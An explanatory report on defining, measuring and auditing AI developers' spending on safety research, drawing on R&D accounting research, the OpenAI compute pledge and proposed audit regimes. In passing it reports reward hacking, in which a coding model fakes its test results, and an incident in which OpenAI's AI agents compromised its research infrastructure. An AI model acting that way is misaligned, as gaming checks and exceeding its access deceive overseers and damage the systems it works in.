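Mazzi, Slack and colleagues (2025), in *R&D Disclosures and Informativeness of Future Earnings*, tested whether what companies write about R&D in their annual reports helps investors anticipate profits. They counted how often 119 research-related terms appeared in the reports of companies in 15 countries that follow IFRS, covering 6,490 company-years. Current share returns were more closely related to future earnings at companies that used the terms more often.

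This was true only of the narrative part of the report, where managers discuss the business. The notes to the financial statements contained little about R&D, since IAS 38 requires little, and what was there was not informative. Companies said almost nothing about how their projects met the conditions for capitalizing development costs. The result also held only in countries with less corruption and in those with strong enforcement of accounting and auditing rules. This suggests that investors consider a company's description of its research only when they have reason to trust it. But companies with promising research may have more to write about, so the study does not prove that the text itself informed investors.

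Capitalization may also benefit investors less under current rules than earlier British evidence suggested. Oswald and Zarowin reported an advantage for UK companies that capitalized development costs, but a 2021 study by Dargenidou and others, cited by Mazzi and colleagues, found that this advantage did not persist under IFRS.

### Estimating R&D capital from market prices

The depreciation rate is the weakest part of any estimate of R&D capital, because companies' accounts don't show it. *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices* (Ewens, Peters and Wang, 2025) estimates the rate from the prices investors and buyers pay for companies. It uses the same approach to estimate how much of selling and administrative spending builds lasting value, for example by training staff or improving how the company is organized.

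Suppose a company has long spent $60 million a year on research. A buyer acquires it, and the price minus the value of everything else implies that the research is worth $400 million. With steady spending, R&D capital is R ÷ d, so d is $60 million ÷ $400 million, or 15%. If the research had been worth $200 million to the buyer, d would be 30%. In the earlier table, raising d from 15% to 30% increased the adjusted return of the firm with flat spending from 4.3% to 6.0%.

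The price paid in one acquisition is a poor guide to the value of the acquired company's research, because the buyer may have overpaid or may have expected savings from combining the two businesses. Researchers therefore need to study many deals and account for companies that failed without finding a buyer. Leaving out those failures makes research appear to hold its value better than it does.

Ewens and colleagues also estimated the rates from share prices, but acquisition prices gave better results in their tests. An analyst who derives R&D capital from share prices also cannot use it to judge whether those prices are too high or too low.

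### What one total leaves out

Suppose four companies have each spent $100 million a year on research for many years.

| Company | What this year's $100 million pays for | Chance of success | Value to the company if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten drug projects at $10 million each | 10% each | $200 million each |
| B | One new aircraft engine | 40% | $500 million |
| C | Significant improvements to existing products | 90% | $120 million |
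| D | A factory process that pollutes less | 90% | Little, since most of the benefit goes to the neighbors |

Companies A, B, C and D all report R&D expense of $100 million, and at a depreciation rate of 15% the formula gives each of them R&D capital of $667 million. The research at A and B is worth $200 million on average, but A has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing, if its projects are independent, compared with 60% for B. Company C's research is worth $108 million on average and is far less risky. Company D's research may be the most useful to the public, although it adds little to profit.

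Estimating R&D capital does not help an investor tell these companies apart, because the formula uses only past R&D expense and an assumed rate. The formula also does not adjust for failed projects, so if company B abandons the engine a year later, the analyst's estimate still counts $85 million of this year's spending as an asset.

Reported R&D expense cannot show how good the work is or how much of it a company gets for its money. If a company raises its researchers' pay by 10%, its R&D expense rises even if they do the same work. If it finds a cheaper way to run experiments, its R&D expense may fall even as it does more research.

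Investors can find some of the missing information elsewhere. A company's track record indicates how well it has used its research budget, but Cohen and colleagues needed at least six years of R&D figures to calculate one, which rules out most young companies. Patents show some of the results of research, though often years after the spending. The text of an annual report may name projects and describe their progress, but managers choose what to include.

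## How a safety research expense could be defined

An R&D total does not show how much a company spends on making its products safe. Since 2023, researchers and policy groups have asked AI developers to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety, and OpenAI has promised to do so. But these requests and OpenAI's promise base the share on different totals, and few specify which costs count.

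### Requests and pledges

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They listed nine research areas for this spending, but did not say how to count a project that makes a model both safer and more capable.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and created the Superalignment team to do the work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually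 spent* reports that a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. It later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety and denied having promised the compute to that team.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing a year when it makes such a pledge, and its capacity then doubles every year. The table shows what share of each year's computing would go to safety research under three readings the source considered possible.

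| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 20 |

The pledge covers only the compute the company had secured at the start, so on the most generous reading, safety research gets at most 2.5% of the company's compute by the fourth year.

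In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research, about 5% at first and perhaps 25% later. In the later stage, at least 70% would serve customers, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Safety would then receive at least 83% of research compute, far more than the third that Bengio and colleagues requested.

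Another 2026 proposal, from the think tank IFP, would give companies incentives to move resources toward safer research or wider use of AI if automated AI research passes specified risk thresholds. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI argues that developers should have to report publicly on their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (reviewed in Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

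Two of the main sets of rules focus on how companies manage risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice asks developers that sign it to give the staff who manage these risks adequate money and computing. Neither requires developers to spend a minimum amount on this work or to publish what they spend.

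The figures developers volunteer cover only parts of their safety work. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was investing "aggressively" in its own research of this kind but gave no total. A company selling shares may also prefer not to emphasize such costs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

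### Three definitions tested on five tasks

A safety research category could include work whose main purpose is safety, activities on a set list, or any amount beyond what a purely commercial developer would spend. The table applies each definition to the same five tasks.

| Task | Main purpose | List of activities | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying how a model works inside) | Counts if the aim is to find or prevent unsafe behavior | Counts | Most of the cost |
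| Testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons | Counts | Counts | Most of the cost |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Unclear, since refusals also protect the company's reputation | Counts if the list names it | Only training beyond what customers want |
| Security against theft and intrusion | Unclear, since it also protects valuable property | Counts if the list names it | Only protection beyond the commercial norm |
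| Monitoring deployed models | For safety, but mostly not research | Research on new monitors counts, but running them does not | Only monitoring beyond the commercial norm |

#### By purpose

Defining safety research by its purpose would follow Topic 730, which defines research and development the same way. A purpose-based definition works well for a team with a single aim, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

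A safety research expense is harder to define when the same improvement serves two aims. OpenAI trains its models against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the intended task. A coding model that stops faking its test results is both safer and a better product. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and expects a regulator to find it very hard to separate the two because the company knows much more about its projects.

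#### By a list of activities

A definition based on a list of research areas would depend less on how a company describes its motives. A regulator could start with the nine areas from Bengio and colleagues or use a newer statement of priorities, such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The nine areas include interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities but do not name refusal training or a developer's own security.

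Broad headings would still leave developers room to choose which expenses to count as safety research. One of the nine areas is robustness, which means a model behaves predictably in new situations. Bengio and colleagues note that some aspects of robustness improve as models get larger. A developer could therefore claim part of the cost of a larger model as robustness research, even if it would have built the model anyway.

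A list would also need a rule for when research becomes routine operation. OpenAI now runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each token. Inventing such a detector is interpretability research, but running it every day is an operating cost. Topic 730 makes a similar distinction for products at the start of commercial production.

#### By extra cost

The third definition is the amount by which the company's spending would fall if it cared only about profit. In principle this solves the problem of mixed aims, because it counts only the extra spending due to concern for safety.

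Monitoring is the easiest case to estimate. OpenAI puts the cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run models rather than train them). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not bill customers for this. At the same rate, a developer with $500 million of monitored compute would spend $100 million on monitoring. If a purely commercial developer would spend $40 million watching for fraud and intruders, the extra cost is $60 million.

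But nobody can observe the $40 million, so the developer has to estimate what a hypothetical company would do, and it can raise its safety figure by assuming that company is more careless. The estimate would also change with the market. If customers began to demand thorough monitoring, a commercial developer would spend the full $100 million, and the extra cost would fall to zero even though the work hadn't changed.

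Some of what a company gives up for safety is never recorded as an expense. After an incident in which its AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. On August 7, it also restricted work on a model called Astra because of its possible hacking ability. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that computing for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% over the following week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. The restriction delayed Astra, but the company used nearly as much computing as before, so an extra-cost figure based on its accounts would leave out most of what it gave up.

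The purpose test is the most practical of the three for a published figure, and a list of activities can serve as a guide to what usually qualifies. The extra-cost test is more useful for thinking about mixed work, but it depends on a comparison that no outsider can check.

### A lab with $10 billion of R&D

Suppose a lab reports $10 billion of R&D expense. This includes $0.2 billion of dedicated safety research and $1.5 billion of training that makes its models both useful and safe. The lab also spends $0.3 billion on safeguards, such as security and monitoring, that it records outside R&D.

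| What the lab counts as safety | Safety cost ($bn) | Total cost used as the base ($bn) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated research only | 0.20 | 10.0 | 2.0% |
| Dedicated research and half of the joint training | 0.95 | 10.0 | 9.5% |
| Dedicated research, all of the joint training and the safeguards | 2.00 | 10.3 | 19.4% |

The last row adds the safeguards to both the numerator and the denominator. If the lab added them only to the safety cost, it would report 20%.

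None of these shares reaches the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the definition. Under the narrowest definition, the lab would have to increase its safety research spending almost seventeenfold to reach a third of its $10 billion. Using the same accounts, a critic could say that the lab spends 2% on safety and its chief executive could say almost 20%.

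Most of the difference comes from the joint training, and splitting it in half is arbitrary. Suppose the lab estimates that training its models only to be useful would cost $1.4 billion, and training them only to be safe would cost $0.6 billion. It could then divide the $1.5 billion in several ways:

- It could count only what safety adds to useful training, which is $0.1 billion. Together with the dedicated research, this gives a safety share of 3%.
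- It could divide the joint cost in proportion to the two separate costs. Safety would get 30% of it, or $0.45 billion, for a share of 6.5%.
- It could count the full $0.6 billion that safety training would cost on its own, for a share of 8%.

Accountants could defend any of these methods, but all three depend on estimates for training runs that never took place.

The treatment of joint training would matter even more if a law set a minimum for safety research. If the law required 15% of R&D expense and counted all joint training, the lab would already comply at 17%, without doing any more safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator that must fix safety's share of a lab's compute before it knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tests, committing to a constant share has little downside unless the safety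 work also makes models more capable. Joint training does make models more capable, which is a reason to leave it out of a required minimum.

### Headcount and compute

The number of people who work on safety is a poor measure of the resources they have, though people may seem easier to count than money. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

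AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make headcount even less informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, the median researcher's daily agent use would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents.

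These figures change quickly. The median rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 by October, which fits the growth rate Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In mid-August, the heaviest tenth of users each consumed more than $7,000 a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top figure at $23,000 a day. Two teams of ten researchers could therefore have very different amounts of work done for them.

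Suppose the invented lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 do dedicated safety research. Each researcher is paid $500,000 a year and uses $2,400 of agents a day for 250 days, or $600,000 a year.

| | Dedicated safety research | All other R&D | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pay ($m) | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| AI agents ($m) | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Training, experiments and other costs ($m) | 90 | 8,810 | 1% |
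| **Total ($m)** | **200** | **9,800** | **2%** |

The lab could truthfully say that a tenth of its researchers work on safety, although their work receives only a fiftieth of the R&D budget. Headcount would instead understate safety's share of spending if a small safety team had an unusually large share of the agents and computing.

Headcount also depends on who counts as a researcher. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organization a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A company that used this broad definition for its safety staff but a narrow one for everyone else would overstate the share of its researchers who work on safety.

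The compute used for safety research is also hard to measure. According to a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic treats all its computing capacity as interchangeable and divides it between serving customers, internal use, research and developing models. Invoices for chips therefore cannot show how much went to safety. To measure that share, the company needs records of what each computing job was for.

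OpenAI appears able to sort at least some of its computing by purpose. It reports that most of the computing for one group of Astra-class experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. It has also sorted its agents' work into stages of research, such as designing, building and analyzing. The stages don't show whether the work was for safety, but a company could record each job's purpose in the same system.

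The total also depends on how the agents are priced. OpenAI's $2,400 is a list price, which may be well above the cost of running the chips. If the invented lab's agents cost half their list price, its safety team's agents cost $30 million rather than $60 million, and the $200 million total is $30 million too high. A safety research category should therefore use the costs that the company records in its accounts.

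### A minimum definition

A minimum definition of safety research expense could be the cost of research projects whose main purpose is to find, understand or reduce serious harm from AI systems. The company would record that purpose before the project begins, so that it could not reclassify a project after seeing the results. Five rules would make the figure easier to interpret:

1. The cost includes pay, contractors, compute, AI agents and a reasonable share of overhead, all measured as in the company's R&D expense.
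2. It excludes the training of models for sale, routine security and the running of monitoring systems. The company reports the cost of each separately and does not add it to the safety total.
3. The company reports its total R&D expense next to the safety figure, and gives safety research's share of its research compute.
4. Grants to outside researchers appear on their own line.
5. The company describes its largest safety projects and explains any change in how it classifies them.

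The invented lab would report $0.2 billion of safety research, or 2% of its R&D expense. Readers would also see the $1.5 billion of joint training and the $0.3 billion of safeguards, and could add part of either to the safety figure if they disagreed with the definition.

AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, which would remove most of the need to judge what the compute was for. A company that used it to make its models more capable would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start with a safety compute minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. Auditors could approve exceptions to the publication requirement for sensitive material.

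Publication is a useful test of whether research benefits anyone outside the company, but requiring it would exclude some important work. A company should not publish every detail of a test that shows how its model could help make a weapon. Researchers might also avoid using the company's newest models and methods in their experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the results less relevant. AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off. A company could instead count unpublished research too, and state how much of its safety research expense led to published work.

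The strongest objection to the minimum definition is that it leaves out safety work built into ordinary training, which may do more good than a separate research team. OpenAI said in August that it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models. Suppose the invented lab does the same and moves 40 of its 100 safety researchers, and their share of the budget, into the group that trains its main models. Its safety research expense falls from $200 million to $120 million, or 1.2% of R&D, even if its models become safer. A lab could report a higher figure by keeping the 40 people in a separate team, even if it ignored their findings.

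Reporting joint training separately only partly answers this objection. That line would rise from $1.5 billion to $1.58 billion, and a reader could not tell whether the extra money made the models safer or only more useful. But a broader definition would be worse, because a lab could raise its safety figure by hundreds of millions of dollars just by changing its estimate of how much joint training is for safety. The narrow figure omits valuable work, but a company could increase it only by assigning people and computing to identifiable projects.

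## Whether a reported safety figure could be trusted

Suppose the invented lab adopts the minimum definition and reports $200 million of safety research, or 2% of its $10 billion of R&D expense. The safety figure comes from thousands of small records, so how far a reader can trust it depends on who made them and who checked them.

### From a computing job to a published total

When a researcher starts a computing job, she tags it with a project code. She could use a safety code for an experiment meant to make a product faster. People could also honestly disagree about which code applies, for example if a model trained to test a monitoring method turns out well enough to sell.

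The lab can check for missing records by adding the time on all jobs to idle time and comparing the total with the capacity it paid for. To find wrong tags, a reviewer has to compare a sample of jobs with the descriptions of their projects. If 5% of the safety jobs have the wrong tag, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 45%. A few large runs may account for most of the cost, so the reviewer should examine all of them.

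*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of audit for AI developers. At the second level, auditors would see records of how a company allocates its compute, and at the third they would see detailed compute accounts backed by cryptographic evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level not yet feasible, and they expect auditors at lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. Better logs could prove that a run took place and how large it was, but someone would still have to judge its purpose.

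Pay is harder to verify than rented computing because no outsider's invoice backs it up, as the accounting firm PBMares points out. A researcher may misremember how she spent her week, or her manager may tell her which code to use on her timesheet. The Defense Contract Audit Agency's audit manual (2025) covers employee interviews and "floorchecks", visits to see who is at work and how they record their time. An auditor at an AI lab could ask researchers what they are working on and compare the answers with their timesheets.

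The lab's safety researchers use $60 million worth of AI agents a year, more than their combined pay of $50 million. If the lab charges the cost of an agent's work to its user's usual project code by default, an afternoon that a safety researcher's agent spends speeding up the main training software will count as safety research. A reviewer could find such cases in the agents' logs.

The lab must also divide shared costs. Suppose the remaining $90 million of the safety figure is for a computing cluster that costs $1.2 billion a year and is busy 80% of the time. Safety jobs use 6% of the cluster's total capacity, or 7.5% of the capacity in use. The lab would charge $72 million to safety if it based the charge on total capacity, and $90 million if it based it on capacity in use. Either method is reasonable, but the first would reduce the safety total from $200 million to $182 million. Under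 the minimum definition, the lab has to use the same method as it does for the rest of its R&D.

Finance staff then review the total, and a board committee may see it. Managers who dislike the result can press for changes at this stage. Shen found that signs of companies shifting costs into R&D were stronger in the fourth quarter, so a reviewer should look closely at tags changed near year-end. The reviewer can do this if there is a dated log of each change and who approved it.

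A lab can publish even an accurate total in a misleading way. It could advertise its safety headcount and put safety's much smaller share of spending in a footnote. It could also call the figure "audited" when an accountant had tested only part of it. Publishing the same set of figures every year, with the accountant's full report, would make both harder to do.

### Forms of assurance

Outside accountants can check the figure as part of the financial statement audit or in a separate engagement. A government agency could also audit it. These options differ in what the checker concludes and who is liable if the figure is wrong.

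| Form | What the checker concludes | Confidence | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in audited financial statements | The statements as a whole follow US GAAP | High | The company; in a share offering, also its directors, underwriters and auditor |
| Separate report: examination | The figure follows a written definition | High | The company for the figure; the accountant for careless work, mainly to the client |
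| Separate report: review | The accountant found no sign that the figure needs material changes | Limited | As for an examination |
| Agreed-upon procedures | A list of tests and their results, with no opinion | None beyond the results | The accountant for performing and reporting the tests properly |
| Regulator's cost audit | The costs are allowable under the government's rules | High for the costs tested | The company, which may have to repay money and, for knowingly false claims, up to three times the government's loss |

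According to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the US standards, an examination aims for "reasonable assurance", the accountants' term for a high level of assurance. The accountant may still miss a serious error, especially if employees conspire to hide it.

Reporting the safety figure in a note to the financial statements appears to offer the best protection. Anthropic filed its registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over material errors in the statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. But auditors plan their work to catch errors large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole. If the lab has $20 billion of revenue and its auditor sets the threshold at 1% of revenue, a common rule of thumb, that threshold is $200 million. The entire safety figure could be wrong without the error reaching $200 million, unless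 the auditor set a lower threshold for that note.

US GAAP has no definition of safety research for an auditor to apply. Until the FASB writes one, a company would probably report its safety research spending outside the audited statements, where the auditor checks it only for obvious conflicts with the accounts.

An examination suits the figure better because the accountant would judge errors against the $200 million itself, so a mistake of $10 million or $20 million could matter. Agreed-upon procedures would be useful in the first year, while the lab is still fixing its records. With these procedures, the accountant might report that 57 of 60 sampled jobs matched their project descriptions and leave readers to decide whether that is good enough.

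Companies already pay for separate assurance reports on other figures outside their financial statements. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. The US accounting profession proposed standards for such reports in 2026, to take effect in 2029 if adopted. None is specific to AI safety, but accountants could examine a safety figure under the general standards on examinations.

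A regulator's cost audit is the most thorough check, but it needs a large staff. GAO's *Formal Assessment Needed to Determine Future Use of Independent Public Accountants* (2025) describes how the Defense Contract Audit Agency fell behind on its audits of contractors' costs, which exposed the government to financial risk. Such an audit makes sense for a safety figure only if public money or a legal requirement depends on that figure.

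### Checking the cost but not the research

An accountant can check any claim that has a clear enough definition. An older article in the Journal of Accountancy explains that the criteria for checking a claim must be suitable and available to readers. It gives the example of a resort that wants to advertise 300 sunny days a year. Once someone has defined a sunny day, an accountant can count the sunny days in the weather records.

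For a safety project, an accountant can confirm that the lab recorded its purpose before it began, that the people and computing were real, and that the costs fit the definition. An AI specialist could help decide whether the work matched the stated purpose. These checks don't establish whether the research was good. A project that passes them may still have been done carelessly and produced a reassuring result that is wrong, and even a careful experiment may find nothing.

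Judging the research takes a technical assessor rather than an accountant, and the methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations of AI systems that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A reader therefore needs both a technical assessment and an accountant's report.

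### The AI audits that developers have agreed to

AI developers are starting to hire outside auditors, mainly to examine their safety practices. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

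The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the state's AI safety law and whether their internal controls are adequate. They must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit covers how developers manage catastrophic risks, and the law does not require them to report what they spend on safety. But an auditor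 who already examines a developer's controls could also check a safety spending figure at modest extra cost.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Desai (2026) raises this problem with the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*, though her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements. The Pentagon had the same problem after Congress required it to use private accountants to clear its audit backlog, and its inspector general had to examine whether they followed auditing standards (DoD Inspector General, *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors*, 2025).

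California has passed a law that sets up a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Brundage and colleagues want a national body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also warn that auditors who depend on a few large clients may go easy on those clients, as happened at Enron. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so AI auditors will find it hard to avoid depending on a few clients.

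### Reasons to inflate or deflate the figure

The evidence on R&D suggests how companies would misreport safety research. The direction depends on who is reading.

| Pressure on the company | Similar behavior with R&D | Design that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A law sets a minimum share for safety | Chinese companies relabeled costs to reach a tax threshold | No threshold |
| Government buyers favor labs that spend more | US companies have a reason to relabel costs for the research tax credit | A fixed definition and a cost audit |
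| The public and employees praise high spending | Companies appear to move office costs into R&D | Reconciliation to total R&D |
| Investors see safety research as a drag on profit | Companies cut research to reach profit targets, or report no R&D figure | A required figure, even if it is zero, and restated past years |

Thresholds are the most dangerous of these because they can reward a lab with a contract for relabeling its spending, which would otherwise bring it only some praise. Suppose a government agency buys only from labs that spend at least 3% of their R&D budget on safety, and the invented lab is $100 million short. It could do another $100 million of safety research, or it could relabel a fifteenth of its $1.5 billion of joint training as safety at almost no cost.

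If lawmakers still want a minimum for safety spending, they should also fund a regulator's audit of the costs. An accountant paid by the lab is a weak safeguard when a large contract depends on the reported figure.

Pressure from investors may instead lower the reported safety figure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a message to investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves. A company that tells investors this could describe safety research as work on product quality, which would lower the figure without changing the work, or it could cut the research.

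A developer might therefore want to report a high figure to lawmakers and a low one to shareholders. Requiring it to give both groups the same figure would help, because exaggerating to please one group would displease the other. R&D figures lack this check because companies report different totals to shareholders and the tax authorities.

Reconciliation to total R&D means showing safety research, joint training and all other R&D as separate lines that add up to the published total. If the lab relabels $100 million of joint training as safety research, the joint training line falls from $1.5 billion to $1.4 billion, and readers can ask why. Relabeling is harder to spot when spending is growing fast. If joint training would have doubled to $3 billion, a reader is unlikely to notice that it rose to only $2.9 billion.

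Restating past years' figures exposes changes in definition. Suppose the lab spends $210 million on safety research next year and also starts counting $150 million of product testing that it used to leave out. It reports $360 million, an increase of 80% over this year's $200 million. If it also spent $150 million on testing this year, restating this year's figure to include it gives $350 million, and the increase shrinks to about 3%.

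### Objections to publishing the figure

One yearly total reveals little about particular projects, though developers may say that it would help competitors. A listed company already has to publish its R&D expense. The minimum definition also includes safety's share of research compute, which is more sensitive because a rival that learned the amount of safety compute from another source could calculate the lab's total research compute. A lab could publish that share a year late. Auditors would see far more than the public, but companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections such as having auditors work on the company's premises under nondisclosure agreements.

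Cost is a smaller problem for large labs than for small ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their second level would cost $1 million or more. That audit covers much more than spending, and $1 million is 0.5% of the invented lab's safety research spending. If the lab's 1,000 researchers also spent ten minutes a week on records for 48 weeks, they would use 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. At $500,000 a year, that costs $2 million. A startup that spends $5 million on safety research could not justify a $1 million audit, so a requirement should exempt small developers or let them use agreed-upon procedures.

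The most serious worry is that labs would try to raise the reported figure rather than reduce risk. The easiest way to raise spending without misreporting it is to run larger experiments, whether or not they teach anyone more. A lab that found a cheaper way to test its models would report less spending on safety research and might look careless. Not setting a minimum share for safety spending reduces this pressure but does not remove it, because journalists and campaigners would still rank the labs. Publishing the largest projects and their results alongside the total would at least let other researchers point out waste.

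Outside assurance could make matters worse if readers misunderstand it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. After an accident, a lab might cite an accountant's clean report on its $200 million figure as proof that it had been careful. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem because the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud. The accountant should therefore state at the top of the report that it covers only the cost of the research, not its quality or the safety of the lab's models.
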